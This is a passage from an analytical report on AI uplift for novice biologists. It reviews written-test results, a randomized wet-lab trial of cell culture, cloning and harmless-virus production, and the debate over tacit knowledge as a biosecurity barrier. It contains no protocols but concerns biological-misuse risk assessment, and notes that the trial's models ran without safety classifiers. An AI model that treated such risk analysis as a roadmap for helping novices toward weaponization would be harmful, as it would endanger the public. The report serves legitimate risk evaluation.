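Four of the tests had expert baselines, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen test against 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Extra time alone does not explain the result, because novices without AI had just as long and scored 5.1% on the VCT. But the experts might have done better with more time, and they worked without AI or colleagues. AI can therefore bring a novice's test score up to that of an expert working alone with limited time. The result does not show how novices with AI would compare with experts who also use AI, as many now do.

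### How far to trust the size of the effect

The results of the six written tests come from only 10 people. Each answered many questions, so the average for these 10 is fairly precise, but another 10 might have used the models quite differently. Some participants in both groups also had experience evaluating or prompting language models. One participant's notes mention past wet-lab work, which is surprising for a novice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that researchers do not yet fully understand how uplift depends on the user.

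The two groups also provide different kinds of evidence. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the laboratory trial, calls both randomized controlled trials. That description is accurate for the programmers, but the 10 people who took the written tests switched conditions in a fixed order. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability, which is valuable in such a small group. However, what a person learned from a model could help with a later question in the internet condition, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

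Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, so those without it may have expected to do badly and given up sooner. The researchers may have reinforced that expectation by asking them, after each task, which obstacles an AI model might have helped them overcome. Most of those who took the written tests were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little incentive to persist with a difficult search.

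A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam and asked participants not to look at the answers for LAB-Bench. Claude Opus 4 also became available halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used it.

These problems make the exact figure unreliable, but they probably do not explain the whole effect. For example, the gap was 31 points on the Human Pathogen test, and the researchers do not list that test's questions among those that participants found online.

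Researchers disagree about how much proof an uplift study should need. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a strict standard for new claims, a p-value below 0.005, because false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous effect. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also want any claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect is small, not just on a non-significant result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies and favours detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. The best choice depends on the decision. A government about to restrict a model needs some estimate of the size of the effect,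 which descriptions alone cannot provide.

### Why models alone often beat people using them

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the questions directly. The models scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology test, compared with 25.3% for novices using AI, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2% for the novices. A novice would often have done better by copying a strong model's answer.

Novices using AI sometimes matched or beat the models working alone. On the Human Pathogen test, they did about as well as the average model, and on Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended questions. But participants had found the Humanity's Last Exam questions online, and the test had only 18 questions, so their lead over the best model was little more than one question.

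Some simple arithmetic shows how a person can lower a model's score. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a share m of questions. Its user keeps a share k of the right answers and manages to correct a share f of the wrong ones. Their combined score is

mk + (1 − m)f

With m = 50%, k = 80% and f = 10%, the combined score is 45%, five points below the model alone. If m rises to 90% while k and f stay the same, the combined score rises to 73%. Uplift has grown, but the combined score is now 17 points below the model alone. The gap widens because a better model gives users fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

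A novice may also ask the question badly, pick a weaker model, or be unable to choose between two models that disagree. About half of the participants with AI expressed doubt about which model to believe, and 83% tried to check what a model had told them. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deference helps only when the model is more reliable than the user, and a novice often cannot tell whether it is. When novices with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

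The pattern also appears outside biology. In 2024 Vaccaro and two other researchers combined the results of 106 experiments, in many fields, on people working with AI. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When the AI was the stronger of the two, the shortfall was 0.54.

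A model's score, the score of people using it, and uplift are therefore three different quantities. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study measure people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Their uplift ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people alone. Their synergy ratio divides the score of people with AI by the higher of the two solo scores. On the Human Pathogen test, the average scores give an uplift ratio of about 4 and a synergy ratio of about 1. On average, novices with AI scored about four times as high as novices alone, but about the same as a typical model alone.

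The scores of people alone and AI alone are not enough to work out how well people will do with AI. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of questions outside biology, used these scores to predict how often people with AI would answer each question correctly. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.55 in one version of the experiment and 0.63 in the other. Even the better prediction accounted for only about 40% of the variation between questions. So a new model could score 10 points higher than the old one on the VCT but raise its users' scores by much less, or by more if its explanations were easier to follow.

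### The objection that the outcome is still a test score

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift with benchmark questions, so the doubts about those questions also apply to their result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a study with a poorly chosen outcome may show that AI raised scores without showing that people became more capable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, four in five participants with AI asked a model for the answer outright, and their written responses often seem to contain text that a model wrote. Some of the uplift may therefore come from people passing on answers they could not explain or use.

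But such a study captures how people and models interact, which an ordinary benchmark leaves out. For this reason, Scale AI argues that tests of real-world risk should move from single questions to longer, interactive tasks. The gap between models and their users supports this, since anyone who tested only the models would have overestimated what novices could do with them on most of these tests.

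Both arguments have merit, but the reply is incomplete. The study shows that novices given a well-written question can get correct answers from a model. In a laboratory, they would first have to work out what to ask, perhaps from a dish of cells that looks slightly wrong, and then carry out the advice by hand.

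## What happened when novices used AI in a real laboratory

Active Site's trial tested whether beginners complete more hands-on laboratory work when they have AI. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most still had some familiarity with science. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the results describe science students better than they describe the general public.

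### How the trial worked

Everyone first took the same four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have AI and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The assignment used numbers from a public source that the team had committed to in advance.

The AI group could use and switch between any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect models from the first half of 2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hazardous requests, so participants probably met fewer refusals than the public would.

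The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. Four people in this group later said they had occasionally used AI despite the team's blocks, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks:

- pipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations
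- molecular cloning, which here meant joining pieces of DNA into two specified products
- virus production, using a harmless virus that cannot copy itself
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains

The trial's core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together stand in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three.

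Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Participants submitted samples under a code, and two couriers who had no part in the judging mixed the two groups' samples together before testing.

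This blinding mattered because the team changed some of the rules. It added an easier pipetting standard on the second day, when few people were passing, and lowered the target for virus production fivefold after the study had ended. Nobody analyzing the data knew who had AI when the team made these changes, so the changes could hardly have been meant to favor one group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no authority over the design.

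### The planned comparisons

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The table below shows the results for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
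|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that means no difference.

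Cell culture came closest to a clear result. In the full analysis, which counts everyone assigned to a group, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without it (p = 0.059). In the per-protocol analysis, which covers only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5%). The risk ratio was 1.28, and the p-value was 0.025, below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

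The per-protocol result is easy to overrate, mainly because the team used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.05. Excluding people who left could also bias the result, since they may differ from those who stayed and AI could affect who stays. But the analysis dropped 13 people with AI and 12 without, so there is no obvious imbalance.

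Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes. If AI had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this because each task tests a separate skill.

People with AI also reached the cell culture target about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. AI therefore probably provides a modest benefit in cell culture, though the trial has not established this.

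More than half of the beginners in the internet group kept human cells alive and growing with no teacher and no AI, although many biologists regard cell culture as something people learn from a mentor. According to METR, experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, and later trials can use this group's success rates as a baseline.

The team also checked whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks. Neither earlier laboratory experience nor earlier AI experience made a detectable difference, and people who used the models heavily did not do significantly better than those who used them little. But comparing subgroups requires far more people than comparing two whole groups, so the trial could easily have missed such differences.

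### The pooled estimate and the 22 steps

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together in one statistical model. The model includes a general skill level for each person and a difficulty for each task. It also assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related but not identical, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws partly on the results of the others.

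The model estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) At that estimate, if 20% of people succeeded without AI, 28% would succeed with it. Under the model, the probability that AI gives any benefit is about 86%.

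For the three core tasks together, the observed risk ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is higher because the AI group was ahead on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests that its slightly lower completion rate was due to chance. Active Site's public summary gives the model's interval as its best estimate of uplift, so readers may mistake a modelled range for the observed one.

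The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the planned test because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data may, even without meaning to, pick one that gives a more interesting answer. However, the team tried several other versions of the model and got similar pooled estimates.

The assumption that the effects are related is harder to check. Most of the successes were in pipetting and cell culture, so those tasks provide much of the information. If AI helps with cell culture for reasons that do not apply to cloning, the statistical model will overestimate the benefit for cloning. Five tasks are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about a "typical" one. Even if the model is right, its interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

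The other analysis measured how far people got. The team divided the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps in total, running from starting a task to completing it. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.)

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 22 steps are successive stages of the same four tasks. Someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so an early lead carries forward. If each step were a separate coin toss, the chance of getting at least 21 heads would be less than 1 in 100,000. The steps are closer to four coin tosses, one for each task, and the chance of four heads is 1 in 16. Even that overstates the evidence, because the same people did all four tasks.

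The count also depends on which steps the team included. Before the trial, the team registered an intermediate milestone for each task, but the one for virus production is not among the 22 steps. Ten people in each group reached that milestone, so the AI group, which was slightly larger, had a slightly lower success rate. Some of the steps were also lenient. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that many people who passed the step for requesting the right DNA had also requested wrong pieces.

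Hong and colleagues also analyzed only the furthest step each person reached on each task, to avoid counting the same lead repeatedly. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped beginners get started and make progress. The team suggests that some might have finished with more time, but the trial did not follow anyone beyond eight weeks.

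### Statistical power

A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect and how common success is. A trial with two people in each group would almost never detect an effect, even if AI were extremely helpful.

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They wanted 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

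n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and 1.282 comes from the 90% power. With the expected rates, the formula gives about 72 people, close to the 75 the team calculated.

The expected success rates were much too high for molecular cloning and virus production. For the internet group, the team had assumed rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of completing all three, which the team raised to 18.8% because people who did well at cell culture would probably also do well at virus production. The actual rate for cell culture was close to expectations, at 55%, but only 18% completed the cloning task and only 12% produced enough virus. Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected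 more people to finish.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would nearly double the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12%. The team originally expected an effect equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.9, and the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant. By the formula above, a trial with 90% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to 12% would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as each group had.

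The trial therefore found no effect on the main outcome, but it did not rule one out. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the whole interval would have to lie close to 1 to show that there was no effect.

The trial does provide evidence against a large effect. The adjusted results of Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based tasks imply a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is outside the trial's interval. The trial limits the absolute difference more tightly. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The gain of more than 21 points that the team had planned for is therefore very unlikely, at least for these models, users and tasks.

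### What the trial left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already set up and stocked. Someone starting alone would have to find a workspace, choose and pay for equipment, and obtain materials. AI might help with some of this, or people might give up before their laboratory skills mattered, but the trial provides no evidence about either possibility.

The team also supplied fresh materials for each stage, so someone who completed all three core tasks had passed three separate exercises, not carried one project through from start to finish. In a real project, a flawed product from one stage goes into the next, and its flaws may not show until much later. The cloning task was simpler than much real cloning work, and Active Site notes that the virus is generally easier to make than influenza. The share of beginners who could carry out a whole project in the same time is therefore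 probably lower than the 5% to 7% who completed the core tasks.

Other rules may have held participants back. They could not study the tasks at home, ask anyone for advice, or use their assigned tools outside sessions. These limits applied to both groups, so it is hard to tell whether they made AI look more useful or less. With more practice, participants might have learned to get better help from the models. METR adds that other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial that starts soon after a model's release will miss those tools.

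The order of the tasks makes individual results harder to compare. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and more of those with AI succeeded. Among the people who succeeded at cell culture, 14 of 53 with AI (26%) went on to produce enough virus, compared with 9 of 42 without it (21%). That gap is smaller in relative terms than the 18% against 12% for the full groups, so some of AI's apparent advantage in virus production may come from its advantage in cell culture. Participants also chose how to divide their time, and the RNA task opened only in session 23, so a low success rate on a task may partly reflect a late start.

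### The pilot with ChatGPT o1

The other published comparison is much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, posted in December 2025, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the other five to use only the internet.

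The task took three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly everyone got through the first day, and everyone who reached the third day finished. Most of the difference came on the second day, when three of the five people with AI succeeded but only one of the four remaining people without it did.

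This difference could easily be due to chance. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, at least three of them would end up in the AI group about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, the gap had to be at least four people to be significant under the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used.

Participants could then try again. The paper reports that, after two attempts, four of five people with AI and three of five without it had finished. But it also reports that only one more person without AI succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring that group's total to two of five.

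The researchers also helped people who were stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people have trouble, but the results therefore do not show what beginners can do alone. The help may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate people with AI from people without it.

The researchers learned more from watching people use the models. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

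The two studies do not contradict each other. The pilot's first-attempt results suggest a threefold increase, but the pilot had so few participants that these results are also compatible with no benefit. The Active Site trial is far stronger evidence about how much AI helps beginners, because it had 15 times as many participants, gave them no expert help and used independent judges who did not know who had AI.

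### Trials with newer models

No published wet-lab uplift trial appears to have used models from 2026. In late 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that uplift studies with more advanced models were still to come.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is studying how using AI models affects people's success at wet-lab tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes this research and says that the institute hopes to release more of the results. The report gives one uplift figure, for planning a virology experiment. People without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

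That figure covers only writing a plan. AISI checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory and found that they could work. This supports its method of scoring plans on paper but does not show that the beginners who wrote plans with AI could have followed them.

Newer trials are lacking partly because they take a lot of work to run. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, which considers finding capable staff a bigger obstacle than money.

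## Why high scores did not become completed experiments

The models in the 2025 trial had done well on tests of laboratory problem-solving, but the people who used them did not finish significantly more work. There are four plausible explanations. The models may have given wrong advice. Novices may have asked poor questions or missed mistakes in the answers. Novices may also have lacked the hands-on skill to carry out good advice. Or the scores may have been a poor guide to how much the models would help beginners, because experts wrote the test questions and a beginner would never have asked them.

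All four explanations could be true at once, and they are hard to tell apart because a failed experiment often looks the same whatever caused it. But they have different implications for newer models, which can correct bad advice but cannot replace the practice a beginner needs at pipetting.

### Wrong advice

The best evidence about the models' advice comes from an analysis of the trial's records that Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They reconstructed what participants had done and read the AI group's conversations with the models. They looked closely at one step of the molecular cloning task, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them. This step required no hands-on skill, and nobody could finish the task without getting it right. The team expected a model with enough context to be able to give correct advice.

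Only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to check what each person had joined together in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. In the trial's original analysis, participants seemed to have done better at this step because 56 of them had requested the right pieces, but many of the 56 had also ordered wrong ones. Only 12 people completed the task, so the other 44 had appeared to fail at the bench.

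| AI group (77 people) | Original analysis | After the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces or method | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount attributes many of the failures to the advice people received rather than to their lab work. The original analysis implied that 44 of the 65 people who did not succeed had failed at the bench, but the recount reduces that number to 17. It also raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29 workable plans). With so few people, the 41% is imprecise (95% interval about 26% to 59%), but it suggests that a beginner with a workable plan had a fair chance of carrying it out.

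The recount cannot show how the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. If 41% of them had also succeeded, about 13 more would have finished, for a total of 25. But the people who chose a workable plan may have been more careful in the laboratory too, and then the others would have succeeded less often. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 31 might have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate in the laboratory could be as high as 41%.

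Judging people by their last attempt could also misclassify some of them. A participant might have chosen the right pieces in the third week, made a mistake in the lab work, and switched to a wrong combination because the right one seemed to have failed. The recount would classify this as a bad choice, although the first failure came from the lab work.

A participant may also have made a bad choice because they misread the advice or left out information the model needed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice in these conversations, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first order sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to order the right materials.

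In cell culture, by contrast, participants mostly needed step-by-step instructions. They got these from the models, and the AI group did somewhat better than the internet group. Two tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with AI helping where its advice was sound.

Bad advice about cloning cannot explain the whole result, because the trial's core work also required people to produce enough virus, and only 14 people with AI did so. Even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded at cloning, at most 14 would have completed all three core tasks, one more than the 13 needed for a significant difference. If cloning success had only doubled, the number completing all three would probably have risen from four to about eight. Better advice could have had a larger effect if people had spent the time they saved on virus production.

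Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on this problem and avoid several of the older models' mistakes. This is good evidence of improvement on problems known to have caused beginners difficulty. However, a comparison based on the older models' mistakes favours the newer models, because they may make different mistakes that nobody has looked for yet.

### Poor questions and unnoticed mistakes

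Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most of them made substantial use of the models. But some used them far more than others, and 40% never uploaded an image, according to Hong and colleagues. A photograph can be the easiest way for a beginner to ask about a dish of cells that looks wrong. METR suggests that images may help with troubleshooting, but that more data is needed to know. The 40% figure may be too high, because the study team could not export uploaded files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of AI use. Anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would be counted as never having sent one.

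People do not seem to have failed mainly because they used the models too little. In cell culture, heavier use went with somewhat higher odds of success, but the result is also consistent with no effect (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). Uploading more images made almost no difference (0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between using AI more and achieving more.

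This evidence is weak because the intervals are wide and because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. A participant whose cells keep dying might send 20 photographs, while one whose cells are thriving sends none. Comparing the two would make sending photographs look harmful even if it helped.

The quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Some of the wrong advice in the trial may therefore have been a response to vague or incomplete questions that a newer model might have handled better.

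This also means benchmark scores could understate how much newer models have improved for beginners. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model answers 70% of questions correctly when an expert words them and 30% when a beginner does, and that a newer model answers 90% and 80% correctly. A benchmark written by experts would show a gain of 20 points, while beginners would see a gain of 50.

The recount also provides evidence about whether novices could spot mistakes. Of the 27 people who used a wrong combination in their last attempt, 23 had ordered the right pieces. They may have been hedging between several suggestions without knowing how to choose.

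Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that this problem is general, because people without knowledge of a field cannot judge whether AI guidance is accurate. She cites experiments in which AI-written procedures contained critical errors that a non-expert would not have recognised.

Participants did get feedback, because they could send their DNA for sequencing and receive the result within a day. But a failed attempt does not reveal whether the plan or the person's technique was at fault, and this is especially hard to work out for someone whose technique is unreliable. Suppose that someone is initially confident in a plan with probability c, that a correct plan succeeds with probability s in their hands, and that a wrong plan always fails. After n failures, their confidence in the plan should be

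c(1 − s)<sup>n</sup> / [c(1 − s)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − c)]

If the probability that a plan is correct, c, is 70%, a skilled person who carries out correct plans successfully 90% of the time should be only 19% confident in the plan after one failure. A beginner who succeeds 40% of the time should still be 58% confident. If the beginner does not improve and each attempt is independent, it would take five failures for them to become as doubtful as the skilled person was after one. Poor technique can therefore make bad advice hard to detect, and a beginner might reasonably spend weeks on a plan that could never work.

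Participants seem to have noticed that the help was disappointing overall. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the models' limits rather than the difficulty of the work.

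### What tacit knowledge means

The usual explanation for failures at the bench is that beginners lack tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. In 1945 Hayek, an economist, described how buyers and sellers act on an understanding of local circumstances that they often cannot fully put into words. In 1966 Polanyi argued that scientists also rely on practices, standards and background assumptions learned from a tradition, some of which never appear in written descriptions of their work.

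In biology the term covers several abilities that people learn in different ways. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives examples of at least three:

- Motor skill is control over one's own movements, such as how hard to press the plunger of a pipette when handling a fragile sample.
- Perceptual judgment is the ability to notice that something looks or smells wrong, such as the faint odour of a contaminated culture.
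- Local adjustment is knowing how to adapt to a particular laboratory, for instance because its incubator runs hot in warm weather.

Reading about a hand movement is a poor substitute for practicing it. Perceptual judgment is easier to teach, at least in part, because a photograph can show what healthy and unhealthy cells look like. Local knowledge is often simple to state once someone has discovered it, but no textbook or language model can reveal that an incubator is faulty before somebody measures its temperature.

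*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) distinguishes weak tacit knowledge, which people could write down but usually don't, from physical know-how and from knowledge that a team holds collectively. A language model could plausibly supply much of the weak tacit knowledge, which the Virology Capabilities Test is partly meant to measure. A high score on the test is therefore evidence that a model has some of what biologists call tacit knowledge, but not that it can improve anyone's physical skills.

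### How much of a barrier it is

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of state weapons programs to argue that instructions are not enough. When the Soviet Union moved production of a biological weapon to a new site, the staff received extensive written procedures and samples. They still needed five years, and closed the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the original site came to work beside them. They also had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. In her view, some know-how is unconscious, so the person who has it could not write it down, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up.

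Olvera makes a similar argument about individuals. She compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she cites the 2025 trial to support her view that AI does little to remove the practical obstacles.

On the other side, Jia and colleagues argue that people treat skills of very different difficulty as a single barrier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate how long each takes to learn:

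| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the last skills are a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic ones. Those skills are widespread. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, however, so these figures are not evidence that the skills are easy to learn alone.

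According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Brent and McKelvey argue in a 2025 RAND paper that people should stop presuming tacit knowledge is a barrier, because it can be broken down into separate abilities, many of which a model can explain in words. They cite a terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself complicated chemistry from the internet. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue more moderately that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

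The historical cases do not settle the dispute. The Soviet example involved large-scale production, which is much harder than a basic laboratory exercise. The self-taught terrorist is a single success in a different science, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record. The two sides also partly address different questions, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley focuses mainly on whole weapons programs, while Jia and colleagues focus on foundational skills.

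The trial is more direct evidence about those skills, and it partly supports each side. About four in five participants passed the pipetting task without a teacher, and the pass rate was nearly the same with and without AI. This counts against the strongest claims about how long basic manual skills take to learn. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, called her account slightly exaggerated and said ordinary hand-eye coordination is enough for most liquids.

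Cell culture is a better test of whether novices can learn hands-on skills without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. The internet group's 55% success rate is evidence that they can. Hong and colleagues call that rate much higher than anticipated, though it was close to what they had assumed when planning the study.

Success in cell culture may depend on reasoning as well as dexterity. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were significantly more likely to succeed. The estimate for the AI group was similar but not statistically significant. Keeping cells alive involves working out why the last batch died, so whether someone succeeds does not necessarily show how dexterous they are.

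Results on the harder tasks better support the view that practical skill is a barrier. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed, and fewer than one in five people in either group produced enough virus. But participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four working weeks. Jia and colleagues estimate that this is enough time to learn basic techniques but may be too little to carry out a long procedure reliably. Some of the 17 may also have followed bad advice at the bench, which the recount would have missed because it checked only their choice of pieces and method.

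Participants in both groups cited YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text. This is plausible, but the AI group divided its use among models from three companies, so YouTube could have ranked above each model even if more people found AI as a whole helpful. The result also gives some reason to doubt that people must learn from a mentor, because a video cannot correct a beginner's mistakes.

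### Questions that a beginner would never ask

A good benchmark question describes the experiment, includes the relevant observations and leaves out most irrelevant details. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this before asking anything. An expert might write that cells began to detach two days after a treatment while untreated cells stayed healthy. A beginner might only ask why the cells look strange, without mentioning the treatment or thinking to check the untreated cells.

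Tests such as the VCT and LAB-Bench use technical terms and questions written by experts, but people often treat the scores as predictions of how much a model will help novices. Hong and colleagues list this mismatch among the possible reasons for the gap between scores and results. The scores may better predict how much a model will help experts.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models partly because the models had done well on benchmark questions about cloning, yet cloning was the task on which they most clearly gave bad advice. The scores were genuine, but the benchmark conditions were more favourable than the trial's. LAB-Bench's cloning questions supply the DNA sequences and a list of possible answers. In the trial, participants had to find the relevant sequences, give them to the model, explain what they wanted to make and decide whether to believe the reply.

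The study by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation, because its novices got useful answers when someone else had already formulated the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's participants also had to do physical work, but it suggests that formulating the problem is a substantial part of the difficulty.

This explanation overlaps with the explanation that novices ask poor questions, but it has a different remedy. Training might help novices ask better questions, although the trial's four-hour course evidently did not make everyone proficient. If the problem is the test, however, its developers need to include the vague and incomplete questions that beginners ask. As METR points out, a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. The trial may therefore underestimate what practised users could achieve, while expert-written benchmarks overestimate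 what beginners will achieve.

### What newer models can change

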